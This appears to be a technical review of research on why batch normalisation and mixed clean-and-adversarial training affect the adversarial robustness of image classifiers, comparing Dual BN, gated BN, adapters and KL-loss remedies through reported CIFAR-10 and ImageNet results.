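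Choosing the clean branch leaves the network open to attack. Zhang and colleagues tested both branches of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The clean branch had 94.91% clean accuracy and 0.10% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, while the adversarial branch had 82.77% and 46.19%. Filters trained on adversarial inputs do not protect a network whose BN layers were trained only on clean ones.

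Xie, Tan and colleagues measured how far apart the clean and adversarial domains are by comparing the accuracy of the main and auxiliary BNs on the same images. They took networks trained with a perturbation budget of 4 and tested them on clean ImageNet images, once with the main BNs and once with the auxiliary BNs. Accuracy was higher with the main BNs, by 3.4 points in the smallest network and 1.9 points in the largest. They concluded that larger networks represent clean and adversarial inputs more similarly.

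The same gap is much larger at larger budgets. Xie and Yuille's network has a gap of 14.9 points at a budget of 16. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the gap grows from 12.1 points at 8/255 to 32.3 at 16/255, with the architecture and dataset held fixed. Stronger attacks may push the domains further apart, but the gap would also grow if robustness to larger perturbations required giving up more clean accuracy. It is therefore a doubtful measure of distance between distributions.

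### Group normalisation as a second test

Replacing BN with group normalisation also removes the mixture, but without creating branches, so nobody has to choose one at test time.

Under mixed training, the network with group normalisation reached 39.5% accuracy against 500-step PGD and 39.0% against 2,000-step PGD. It was as robust as the network with batch normalisation trained only on adversarial inputs, and its clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher.

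This is the paper's most informative experiment on the two-domain hypothesis. A network with group normalisation has only one scale and one offset per channel, which clean and adversarial inputs share, so duplicate parameters cannot explain its robustness.

One remaining gap in the argument is that Xie and Yuille report no group-normalised network trained only on adversarial inputs. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether mixing in clean inputs still makes such a network less robust. If adversarial-only training had reached 45%, for instance, mixing would be reducing robustness even without shared statistics.

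Group normalisation also changes more than the mixing of clean and adversarial statistics. It does the same calculation in training and testing, while BN switches to running statistics at test time. Xie and Yuille found that making BN more consistent between the two improved robustness by up to three points, so consistency could account for a small part of the gain. The gain was also measured against targeted attacks, which are easier to withstand than untargeted ones.

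### The running statistics of the two branches

After training with Dual BN, each branch holds its own running mean and variance for every channel. Xie and Yuille picked 20 channels at random from a residual block in their ResNet-152 and plotted both sets of statistics. The two sets differed clearly, with larger means and variances in the adversarial branch.

They took this as direct support for the hypothesis, because both kinds of image had passed through the same convolutional filters. The larger variances are also consistent with the noisy features in the denoising work, since independent noise adds variance. Noise doesn't explain the larger means as easily, because noisier inputs to a layer can lower a channel's mean as well as raise it.

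Xie and Yuille compare their result with the training of generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Engineers often give the second network batches that contain only real or only generated images. As the generator improves, its images look more like real ones, and if training succeeds, one set of BN statistics usually suits both by the end. In Xie and Yuille's experiments, the statistics for clean and adversarial images still differed at the end of training.

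The plot is weaker evidence than it appears because the branches also had different scales and offsets, as Zhang and colleagues later pointed out. It covers only one block and does not measure how much of the difference would affect the classifier.

### Smaller budgets and simpler datasets

Xie and Yuille limit their claim by reporting cases in which mixed training with one BN worked. When they reduced the ImageNet budget from 16 to 8, it produced a network that withstood strong attacks. They also cite two earlier papers in which it worked on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Their explanation is that a smaller budget or a simpler dataset brings the domains closer together, so one set of statistics can serve both.

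On CIFAR-10, this exception does not survive a stronger evaluation. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained with one BN at 8/255 appeared robust under PGD-10 but lost most of its accuracy under AutoAttack. At 16/255 the contrast was more extreme:

| Network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One BN | 93.70 | 29.86 | 0.48 |
| Dual BN, adversarial branch | 61.84 | 31.67 | 23.14 |

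Dual BN therefore helps in more settings than Xie and Yuille claimed, including on a small dataset, at a moderate budget, and under attacks that do not aim at a random class. But the same result weakens their explanation. If the domains were close together on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as they supposed, one BN should have been enough. Either the domains are far apart there too, or something other than the distance between them causes a single BN to fail.

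### Several kinds of perturbation

If adversarial inputs form a domain of their own, different attacks may form different domains. Xie, Tan and colleagues had already suggested one auxiliary BN for each source of training images. They tried a third BN for clean images altered by rotation, shearing and similar changes. This raised accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9% in their smallest network and made no difference in the largest.

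In *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to attacks with different distance limits. An $\ell_\infty$ attack limits the largest change to any pixel value, an $\ell_1$ attack limits the sum of the absolute changes, and an $\ell_2$ attack limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under what they call the multi-domain hypothesis, clean images and these three types of attack form four domains.

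They support it with a proof for linear classifiers. For such a classifier with weights $w$, the worst perturbation depends only on $w$ and the label, so every image with the same label receives the same one. An attack moves the whole distribution for that label by a fixed vector. With $d$ input values and a budget of $\epsilon$ for both attacks, the distributions after an $\ell_1$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attack lie

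$$\epsilon\sqrt{d-1}$$

apart in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other.

The proof treats each label separately, whereas BN computes its statistics over both labels together. The perturbations for the labels $+1$ and $-1$ point in exactly opposite directions, so in a batch with equally many of each label, the average displacement is zero for every kind of attack. The distributions for each label can therefore be far apart even though all four kinds of batch have the same means.

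#### How the gate works

Gated Batch Normalization (GBN) has one BN branch for each domain and a small network, the gate, that estimates which domain an input belongs to. Because the gate chooses at test time, nobody has to label the inputs. If $\hat{x}^k$ is the output of branch $k$ and $g_k$ is the weight that the gate gives to that branch, the layer outputs

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k=0}^{3} g_k\,\hat{x}^k .$$

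During training, Liu and colleagues send each batch through the branch for its domain and update that branch's running statistics. They train the gates to predict the domain and the rest of the network to classify the images. Using each gate to select a single branch instead of taking a weighted sum worked about as well.

They compared GBN with several defences on CIFAR-10, using a 20-layer network and budgets of 12, 0.5 and 0.03 for the three kinds of attack, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An image counts as correct in the robust column only if the network withstands every attack:

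| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | All attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One BN, all four kinds of input | 80.6 | 28.2 |
| Two gated branches, clean and adversarial | 79.4 | 20.7 |
| GBN, four branches | 80.7 | 48.7 |

The best earlier defence against several kinds of attack reached 37.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, GBN reached 38.9%, the two-branch network 20.0% and the network with one BN 4.6%.

GBN also did worse on kinds of attack it had not trained on. Accuracy under an $\ell_2$ PGD attack fell from 69.5% to 41.8% when Liu and colleagues left $\ell_2$ inputs out of training, and accuracy under an $\ell_1$ attack fell from 58.5% to 40.9% when they left out $\ell_1$ inputs. The multi-domain hypothesis predicts these drops, but a network with ordinary BN could also benefit from training on the kind of attack used to test it.

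#### Problems with the evidence

Some of the reported accuracies are inconsistent. A network's accuracy under AutoAttack cannot exceed its accuracy under any of the component attacks. For the two-branch network on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report 40.8% under AutoAttack but only 14.5% under Square Attack, which is one of its components. The two figures cannot both be right unless they come from different test images or different runs.

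GBN's own results give reason for caution. A single gradient step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 56.0%, while a ten-step attack with the same $\ell_\infty$ budget left it at 72.9%. More steps should normally do at least as much damage, so the gradients may be misdirecting the attack.

Liu and colleagues attacked the gates by further perturbing adversarial images so that the gates would misclassify their domain. The network classified between 71.4% and 73.2% of these images correctly. Accuracy under plain PGD was lower, between 58.5% and 69.5% depending on the kind of attack. Because the attack on the gates did less harm than plain PGD, it is a poor test of them. A better test would target the gates and the classifier together.

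The first-layer results are the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues plotted the running statistics of the four branches in two networks. The statistics differed clearly in an early layer of one network, the 16-layer VGG-16, but were almost indistinguishable in the first layer of both. Yet when Liu and colleagues put GBN into only one layer of VGG-16, it worked best near the input and worse in deeper layers.

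The gates show a similar pattern. In the 20-layer network, the first gate identified the domain correctly for 80% to 89% of inputs, depending on the domain, and the last gate for 63% to 69%. A gate uses the whole pattern of activations, so it can distinguish inputs whose channels have the same mean and variance. Liu and colleagues do not explain why the statistics in the first layer are similar.

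If GBN's robustness came from its separate means and variances, a layer where the four sets hardly differ should gain little from having them. The gain in such a layer must come largely from something else, perhaps the gate or the way separate batches change the training of later layers.

### Two changes at once

Xie and Yuille attribute Dual BN's success to its separate statistics. But Dual BN also uses a separate scale and offset for each type of input, so their comparison with a single BN cannot distinguish the two effects.

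The scale and offset alone can make the two branches behave as different classifiers, even with identical statistics. Suppose a channel's activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 after normalisation, for both clean and adversarial inputs. With a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, half of the activations are positive and pass through the ReLU. With an offset of −1, only 16% do. A branch for adversarial inputs could learn such an offset for channels that an attack easily manipulates, nearly switching them off, while the clean branch could keep them fully active because they help with clean images.

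This would explain most of the results with Dual BN: high clean accuracy in one branch, high robustness in the other, and the failure of the clean branch under attack. The two-domain hypothesis explains them equally well.

Liu and colleagues count GBN's extra normalisation parameters as additional pairs of means and variances, which may mean that the branches share a scale and offset. But GBN also adds a trainable gate to every normalisation layer, so it too changes more than the statistics and does not resolve the question.

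That leaves group normalisation as the main evidence for the statistics alone, and that evidence comes from one network under targeted attacks. A more direct test keeps BN and separates either the statistics or the scale and offset, while clean and adversarial inputs share the other pair.

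## The case that separate trainable parameters matter more

Rebuffi et al. and Zhang et al. both ran this more direct test and found that clean and adversarial inputs can share statistics if each kind of input has a few trainable parameters of its own.

### Two tasks in one network

Zhang and colleagues explain the finding with a two-task hypothesis, in which mixed training gives the same weights two conflicting jobs: classifying clean inputs and resisting attacks. On this view, training could fail even if clean and adversarial activations had identical means and variances.

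Gradients show how such a conflict works. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the shared weights, and $g_a$ the gradient of the adversarial loss. With equal weight on both losses and a small step size $\eta$, one training step changes the clean loss by approximately

$$-\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\|g_c\|^2 + g_c^\top g_a\right).$$

If $g_c = (1, 0)$ and $g_a = (-2, 1)$, the bracket equals $1 - 2 = -1$. The step lowers the average of the two losses but raises the clean loss.

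A parameter that only one kind of input uses avoids this conflict, because it receives a gradient from only one loss. Rebuffi and colleagues borrow the idea from work on adapters, which are small trainable parts that a network keeps separately for each domain while sharing everything else. If $\psi$ stands for the shared parameters and $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ for the adapters, training minimises the average of

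$$\alpha\, L(f(x;\psi,\phi_{\text{clean}}),y) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta;\psi,\phi_{\text{adv}}),y).$$

Dual BN fits this description, with the scales and offsets as adapters. It also separates the statistics, which the adapter account treats as unnecessary.

*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that the two gradients conflict on synthetic data, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and that the conflict grows with the perturbation budget. Its measure combines the lengths of the gradients with $1-\cos(g_c,g_a)$, which depends only on the angle between them. Some of the growth could therefore come from longer gradients instead of a wider angle.

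### Normalisation layers on ImageNet

Rebuffi and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet with the mixed loss and a budget of 4/255. They compared batch, layer and group normalisation, each with either a shared scale and offset or separate ones for clean and adversarial inputs.

With everything shared, robust accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero by the end of training under all three kinds of normalisation. With separate scales and offsets, all three kinds gave high clean and robust accuracy. Dual BN ended with robust accuracy above 34%, and BN with shared statistics but separate scales and offsets matched it.

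Robustness disappeared with layer and group normalisation even though neither method mixes clean and adversarial statistics. This is the strongest evidence here against the two-domain hypothesis.

The BN run with shared statistics shows that adversarial inputs don't need their own statistics, but it may not test whether mixing clean and adversarial statistics does harm. In that run, the adversarial branch used the running statistics even during training, when BN normally uses those of the current batch. If only clean inputs contributed to the running statistics, the network never normalised with mixed statistics.

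### The dispute over group normalisation

Xie and Yuille found that group normalisation with a shared scale and offset was as robust as Dual BN. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute their different result to their stronger, untargeted attack, which they think reveals failures that Xie and Yuille's targeted attack missed.

This is plausible, but Rebuffi and colleagues report no untargeted attack on a network trained with Xie and Yuille's method. The two experiments also differed in other ways:

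- Xie and Yuille trained against 30-step PGD, and Rebuffi and colleagues against two-step PGD.
- The budgets were 16/255 and 4/255.
- Rebuffi and colleagues combined group normalisation with weight standardisation, which gives the filter weights themselves a standard mean and variance.

The number of attack steps used in training could matter a great deal. When Xie and Yuille cut it from 30 to five, their network with one BN lost all its robustness against long attacks. They did not report the same test for group normalisation.

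The two groups also disagree about ordinary BN. Xie and Yuille found that a single BN worked on ImageNet once they reduced the budget to 8/255, but Rebuffi and colleagues saw it fail at 4/255. A smaller budget should bring the two domains closer together, so the distance between them does not explain the difference, though the training attack might.

Zhang and colleagues later compared several kinds of normalisation on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, using ten-step PGD for training and AutoAttack for testing. For networks with separate scales and offsets, the table gives the more robust branch:

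| Network and normalisation | Shared: clean (%) | Shared: AutoAttack (%) | Separate: clean (%) | Separate: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, layer | 75.12 | 11.80 | 62.56 | 16.90 |
| ResNet, group | 81.85 | 14.50 | 70.27 | 18.30 |
| ResNet, instance | 92.55 | 1.20 | 52.29 | 16.10 |
| Vision transformer, layer | 92.21 | 1.84 | 58.02 | 12.44 |

Under AutoAttack, group normalisation with a shared scale and offset kept about four fifths of the robustness it had with separate ones, so a stronger test attack cannot fully explain its collapse on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was also 11.6 points higher than with separate parameters, which makes the shared version a reasonable choice for some users.

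The results for instance normalisation suggest that separate parameters matter more. Like group normalisation, it does not mix statistics across inputs, but robustness almost vanished without separate parameters. Layer normalisation preserved robustness in the residual network but not in the vision transformer. Avoiding mixed statistics is therefore not enough to make mixed training work, and the outcome depends on the architecture for reasons that neither hypothesis explains.

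### A token of 768 numbers

If the two tasks only need some separate parameters, those parameters do not have to be in normalisation layers. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this with ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector called a token, and uses attention layers to pass information between tokens.

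The network also has a classification token, a trainable vector of 768 numbers that it processes alongside the patches. Rebuffi and colleagues used two of these tokens, one for clean inputs and one for adversarial inputs, and shared all other parameters. Their final classifier averages the patch tokens and ignores the classification token, so the classification token can affect the prediction only by changing the patch tokens through attention.

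The vision transformer uses layer normalisation, which has no batch statistics to mix. Without adapters, mixed training at 4/255 nevertheless gave 82.37% clean accuracy and no robustness. With adapters, the results on ImageNet were:

| Separate part | Extra parameters | Clean mode: clean (%) | Robust mode: clean (%) | Robust mode: PGD-40 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that turns patches into tokens | 591,000 | 83.51 | 77.68 | 50.69 |
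| Vectors that mark patch positions | 151,000 | 83.65 | 77.75 | 49.99 |
| All scales and offsets | 38,000 | 83.63 | 77.65 | 50.02 |
| Classification token | 768 | 83.56 | 77.69 | 49.87 |

Clean mode uses the adapter trained on clean inputs, and robust mode uses the one trained on adversarial inputs. The extra token gives almost the same results as separate scales and offsets with about 49 times fewer additional parameters. In clean mode, the network also exceeds the 82.64% reached by standard training.

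Adversarial-only training still gave higher robust accuracy, 56.19%. Most of that difference comes from the weights on the two losses. In the published version of Rebuffi and colleagues' paper, putting 10% of the weight on the clean loss gave 82.38% clean accuracy in clean mode and 56.09% under PGD-40 in robust mode. The result also holds under a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack, where accuracy was 53.98% in robust mode and 54.15% after adversarial-only training.

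These experiments show that separate statistics are unnecessary, at least in this architecture. They also show that almost all the weights can serve both tasks, so a tiny change in the network must be enough to resolve any conflict between them. Rebuffi and colleagues do not explain why 768 parameters make such a difference.

The conflict also depends on the budget. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the vision transformer without adapters at budgets of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4/255 and attacked each version at 4/255. Robust accuracy collapsed during training at every budget except 0.5/255.

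### Separating the statistics from the scale and offset

Rebuffi and colleagues did not try the opposite combination, separate statistics with a shared scale and offset. Zhang and colleagues ran all four combinations on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. Where the network has two branches, the table gives the adversarial one:

| Statistics | Scale and offset | Clean at 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack at 8/255 (%) | Clean at 16/255 (%) | AutoAttack at 16/255 (%) |
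|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06 | 7.03 | 93.70 | 0.48 |
| Separate | Separate | 82.77 | 46.19 | 61.84 | 23.14 |
| Shared | Separate | 81.86 | 44.63 | 60.02 | 23.43 |
| Separate | Shared | 85.49 | 42.96 | 55.91 | 10.64 |

The shared statistics in these runs come from a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs, so the third row covers the case that Rebuffi and colleagues did not test. Separate scales and offsets are enough to match Dual BN at the larger budget and come within 1.6 points of it at the smaller one.

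PGD-10 would have hidden these differences at 8/255. All four networks scored between 49.39% and 51.33% against it.

Zhang and colleagues call their results a "thorough refutation" of earlier claims about the importance of the statistics. The results at 16/255 support a strong conclusion, since separate statistics alone recover only 45% of the robustness that Dual BN adds to a single BN. At 8/255, however, separate statistics recover 92% and separate scales and offsets recover 96%, so either change is nearly sufficient by itself.

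The remaining difference at 8/255 is 1.67 points, which is weak evidence without repeated runs. The paper lists Dual BN at 16/255 as 23.14% in two tables and 22.51% in the others, so figures for nominally the same set-up can vary by more than half a point. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the result at 8/255 in their discussion, and attribute the weaker one at 16/255 to the greater difficulty of training with large perturbations.

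At 8/255, the network with separate statistics and a shared scale and offset has almost the same robust accuracy with either set of statistics, 42.96% with the adversarial set and 42.95% with the clean set. Its clean accuracy rises to 89.22% with the clean set. A user can therefore run every input through the clean statistics without guessing which inputs are adversarial. Compared with the adversarial branch of Dual BN, this gains 6.5 points of clean accuracy and loses 3.2 points of robust accuracy.

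Separate statistics must have helped by leading the shared filters to learn something different during training, which is close to what Xie and Yuille originally proposed. The benefit cannot come from matching the statistics to the inputs at test time, because the clean statistics work equally well on adversarial inputs.

At 16/255 the two sets of statistics no longer give similar classifiers. With the clean statistics, the network has 86.35% clean accuracy and no robustness, even though both branches share scales and offsets. Separate statistics can evidently switch the network between two behaviours, much as separate tokens do, but here the adversarial branch has less than half the robustness of Dual BN.

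### Trainable parameters can repair mixed statistics

Separate scales and offsets work, perhaps because they let the network handle two tasks, or perhaps only because they undo the damage from mixed statistics, as the two-domain hypothesis would allow.

In the earlier numerical example, mixture statistics left neither the clean nor the adversarial activations standardised. A scale of 1.30 and an offset of 0.25 would return the clean activations to mean 0 and variance 1, and a scale of 0.87 and an offset of −0.17 would do the same for the adversarial ones. With separate scales and offsets, gradient descent can find these values if they help, so the third row of the table above cannot rule out the two-domain hypothesis.

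The same objection applies to an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues swapped the statistics. They trained a network with Dual BN at 16/255 but normalised adversarial inputs with clean statistics and clean inputs with adversarial statistics. The adversarial branch reached 59.56% clean accuracy and 22.40% under AutoAttack, almost the same as ordinary Dual BN. In a related run, they updated the weights using only adversarial inputs but took the batch statistics from clean inputs. This network's accuracy under PGD-10 was comparable to that of standard adversarial-only training.

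Zhang and colleagues ask why mixed statistics should destroy robustness if purely clean and purely adversarial statistics both preserve it. The mean of an equal mixture lies halfway between the clean and adversarial means, so it should fit adversarial inputs better than the clean mean does. This is a good argument against the idea that statistics must match their inputs, but the network with crossed statistics still had a separate scale and offset for each branch, which could compensate for the mismatch.

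In a better test, the separate parameters sit where they cannot correct the normalisation. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with ordinary BN throughout and two linear output layers, one for clean inputs and one for adversarial ones. Every normalisation layer therefore used mixed statistics and a shared scale and offset. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the adversarial output layer gave 60.72% clean accuracy and 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. The clean output layer gave 91.43% clean accuracy and 1.30% under AutoAttack.

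Changing only the output layer therefore recovers about 73% of the robustness that Dual BN adds in the same comparison. The layers below still have mixed statistics, so these cannot be what makes a fully shared network collapse to 0.48%. Mixed statistics might still account for some of the remaining six-point gap, but that gap could equally come from separating the tasks only at the output layer.

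### An extra loss in place of extra parameters

Zhang and colleagues also restored robustness without separating anything. They kept one BN and added a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities $p$ lies from another set $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The added loss penalises the network for giving a clean image and its adversarial version different predictions, and is zero only when the two sets of predictions agree. At 16/255, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.48% to 23.60%, slightly above Dual BN. Clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86% but stayed seven points higher than in the adversarial branch of Dual BN.

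This is a serious problem for the two-domain hypothesis, because the statistics remained mixed. It also shows that separate parameters are not necessary. Zhang and colleagues interpret the extra loss as another way to reduce the conflict between the tasks, and connect it with TRADES, an established adversarial training method that uses a similar loss term.

That interpretation makes the two-task hypothesis hard to refute. Separate parameters let the network behave differently on clean and adversarial inputs, while the KL loss makes its behaviour on the two more similar. If opposite remedies both count as support, the hypothesis needs a more precise statement of what the conflict is and when a remedy should fail.

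A similar remedy, logit pairing, added only 2.1 points of robustness to Xie and Yuille's network with one BN on ImageNet. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, since the two losses compare outputs differently and the datasets and attacks also differ.

### Robustness to the training attack alone

The network with one BN at 16/255 learned both of its training tasks reasonably well. Its clean accuracy was high, and under PGD-10, which matches the ten-step PGD used in its training, it came within two points of the adversarial branch of Dual BN. It failed only against AutoAttack. If clean accuracy and robustness simply competed for the same weights, a fully shared network should have done poorly on at least one of the two training tasks.

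This fits the earlier suggestion that the network learns to hinder its training attack without becoming much harder to fool. Conflict between the tasks may encourage this shortcut, because true robustness at this budget greatly reduces clean accuracy. Separate parameters would reduce the pressure by giving clean inputs their own mode. The KL loss would act more directly, although no experiment has yet isolated the mechanism.

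Rebuffi and colleagues describe the collapse of their vision transformer as catastrophic overfitting. The term usually means that a network trained with single-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones. They also saw this in networks with separate classification tokens when they trained with single-step attacks at the recommended step sizes, but smaller steps prevented it. So separate parameters don't guarantee robustness if the training attack is poor, and a better training attack might make separate parameters less important.

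A useful experiment would be to train fully shared networks with increasingly strong untargeted attacks and test each one with AutoAttack. If robustness returned, the training attack was the main problem; otherwise, the case for separate parameters would be considerably stronger.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of either ablation, and Xie and Yuille do not appear to have replied. Papers on related problems still use both explanations.

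*DisCoPatch* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, still attributes BN's difficulties to the different distributions of clean and adversarial inputs. *ExGrad* (2026) instead treats the problem as how to combine gradients. It measures how several candidate updates would change the network's margin against adversarial inputs, then uses the results to choose one combined update.

The nearest new evidence comes from *SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which trained networks that users can cut down to several smaller widths. Each width had its own output layer, but all widths shared the filters. On CIFAR-10, the separate output layers raised accuracy by up to 4.71% and PGD-7 robustness by up to 7.71%. Separate output layers can thus reduce interference between tasks that share filters. But these layers separate network widths, not clean and adversarial inputs, and the networks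 already had Dual BN, which Tareen and colleagues justify by the mismatch between the clean and adversarial distributions. They also trained and tested with the same seven-step attack, so their networks could still have the kind of weakness that AutoAttack revealed in networks with one BN.

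## The case that normalisation itself makes networks fragile

Under both the two-domain and two-task hypotheses, the problem comes from training that combines clean and adversarial inputs. Galloway and colleagues found that their networks with BN were easier to attack than those without it, even after standard training on clean inputs alone.

### Standard training with and without BN

Galloway and colleagues trained the same architectures with and without BN and attacked them with 20-step PGD. They mostly chose VGG networks because these plain stacks of convolutional layers were designed without BN, so removing it would disturb little else. Their perturbation budgets were small, at about 4 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.6 for ImageNet on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

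| Network and dataset | Clean, no BN (%) | Clean, BN (%) | PGD-20, no BN (%) | PGD-20, BN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer VGG, SVHN | 92.6 | 94.5 | 27.1 | 10 |
| 8-layer VGG, CIFAR-10 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 52.9 | 35.7 |
| 13-layer VGG, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 40.3 | 28.5 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 20.3 | 14.9 |
| 16-layer VGG, ImageNet | 90.4 | 91.5 | 32.8 | 22.0 |

The ImageNet row gives top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores. The wide residual network in the "no BN" columns still has one BN layer, before the classifier. Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights, lets it train without the others.

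The paper's abstract reports double-digit losses of robustness on five datasets. The VGG networks lost that much on the smaller datasets, but the residual network lost only 5.4 points. On ImageNet, the losses ranged from 8.5 to 11 points in top-5 accuracy and from 2.4 to 4.2 points in ordinary accuracy. Architecture also affects robustness. Among the pretrained ImageNet networks, a 121-layer DenseNet with BN kept 34.8% top-5 accuracy under attack, more than three of the four VGG networks without BN did.

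Results for random noise were less consistent. Adding BN lowered accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 79% to 73% for the 8-layer VGG and from 69% to 58% for the residual network. On ImageNet, however, the 16-layer VGG was more accurate on noisy images with BN (65.4%) than without it (60.7%), although it was less accurate with BN under PGD.

A network can appear robust to PGD because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack, so Galloway and colleagues also ran a transfer test. They generated adversarial images on one ImageNet network and tested them on others. They interpreted the results as agreeing with the direct attacks, but whether networks with or without BN did better depended on the source network. When the images came from an 11-layer VGG with BN, the 13-layer VGG classified 58.2% of them correctly without BN and 45.0% with it. When they came from the 11-layer VGG without BN,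 the 13-layer VGG did worse without BN (37.8%) than with it (42.9%). The 16-layer and 19-layer networks followed the same pattern. Attacks seem to transfer best between networks of the same kind, so this test cannot show which kind is more fragile.

### Weight decay as a substitute

Ioffe and Szegedy suggested that networks with BN need less of other forms of regularisation, such as weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. Galloway and colleagues tested how replacing weight decay with BN affects robustness.

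They used a small fully connected network with two hidden layers, one of which could have BN, and enlarged the MNIST images from 28 pixels a side to 56 and then 84. The table gives accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.1:

| Image width | Neither (%) | BN only (%) | Weight decay only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7 | 22.9 | – | – |
| 56 | 53.2 | 8.6 | 87.9 | 66.2 |
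| 84 | 47.6 | 6.1 | 87.9 | 65.1 |

Larger images made the network easier to attack when it was trained without weight decay. With weight decay and no BN, robustness was the same at both larger sizes. Galloway and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is not inherently linked to the number of inputs.

Weight decay helps because it limits $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, the worst-case change in a linear unit. Enlarging the image adds terms to this sum, and weight decay can offset the increase by shrinking each weight.

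BN interferes with this remedy. Suppose weight decay multiplies all the weights of a filter by some $c$ between 0 and 1. The activations, their mean and their standard deviation all shrink by the same factor, and

$$\frac{ch - c\mu}{c\sigma} = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Apart from the effect of the tiny constant $\kappa$, the layer's output and its sensitivity to a perturbation stay the same. Weight decay can then reduce sensitivity only in layers without BN after them. The small network had such layers, which fits the results in the table, where weight decay helped the network with BN a great deal but still left it more than 20 points behind.

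*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports the same kind of compensation in convolutional networks. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. As the experiment limited this norm more tightly in the convolutional layers, it rose in the BN layers. Removing BN improved robustness but noticeably lowered test accuracy and made the networks harder to train.

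### Depth and exploding gradients

Galloway and colleagues connect their results to a proof by Yang and colleagues that gradients in a newly initialised network grow exponentially with the number of BN layers. When gradients are large, small changes near the input can cause large changes at the output.

Experiments on MNIST with networks of up to 60 layers partly support this. Networks with BN stopped being trainable at around 40 layers. Up to about 25 layers, where they still trained well, larger batches made them less robust. Networks without BN became more robust as they got deeper.

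Exploding gradients cannot be the whole cause, however. They arise when gradient growth multiplies across BN layers, and the small MNIST network had only one BN layer but still lost 44 points of robust accuracy.

Galloway and colleagues also propose that stacked BN layers amplify the dependence of each image's activations on the rest of its batch. In their demonstration with a linear network at initialisation, points from two classes started out well separated but were mixed by the fourteenth layer. If this were the main cause of the fragility, layers that normalise each image separately should avoid it.

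### Other normalisation layers do similar harm

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, tested this prediction. They gave seven combinations of network and dataset each of the four common kinds of normalisation, and trained all of them on clean inputs. The table shows four of the seven, with accuracy under PGD at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25:

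| Network and dataset | None (%) | Batch (%) | Instance (%) | Layer (%) | Group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11-layer VGG, SVHN | 63.9 | 51.2 | 45.8 | 56.8 | 56.4 |
| 16-layer VGG, CIFAR-10 | 34.0 | 28.6 | 13.4 | 28.9 | 26.7 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.0 | 19.5 | 13.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

Every kind of normalisation reduced robustness in all seven cases. Only BN uses batch or running statistics, so neither dependence on the batch nor a mismatch between running statistics and adversarial inputs can be the main cause.

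A trade-off with clean accuracy does not explain the losses in robustness. BN raised clean accuracy in every case, but instance normalisation lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 71.6% to 68.0% and also halved its robustness.

### Useful features that are easy to disturb

Benz and colleagues think normalisation changes which features a network learns. They treat a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, and use definitions from earlier work for a task with labels $y = \pm 1$. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

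$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that is not robust is called non-robust, or fragile. The features in the earlier 100-feature model are all fragile, since each has a correlation of 0.3 with the label on clean inputs and −0.3 after the attack.

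Benz and colleagues' best evidence comes from datasets that separate the two kinds of feature. In one, only fragile features predicted the label. An 18-layer residual network with BN began to learn this dataset after about 25 epochs, while the same network without BN never did better than chance.

In another dataset, each image combined the robust features of one class with the fragile features of another, so the network's predictions showed which kind it used. With BN, the network first relied on the robust features, reaching about 80% accuracy on them within a few epochs, then largely switched to the fragile ones. Without BN, it relied on the robust features throughout.

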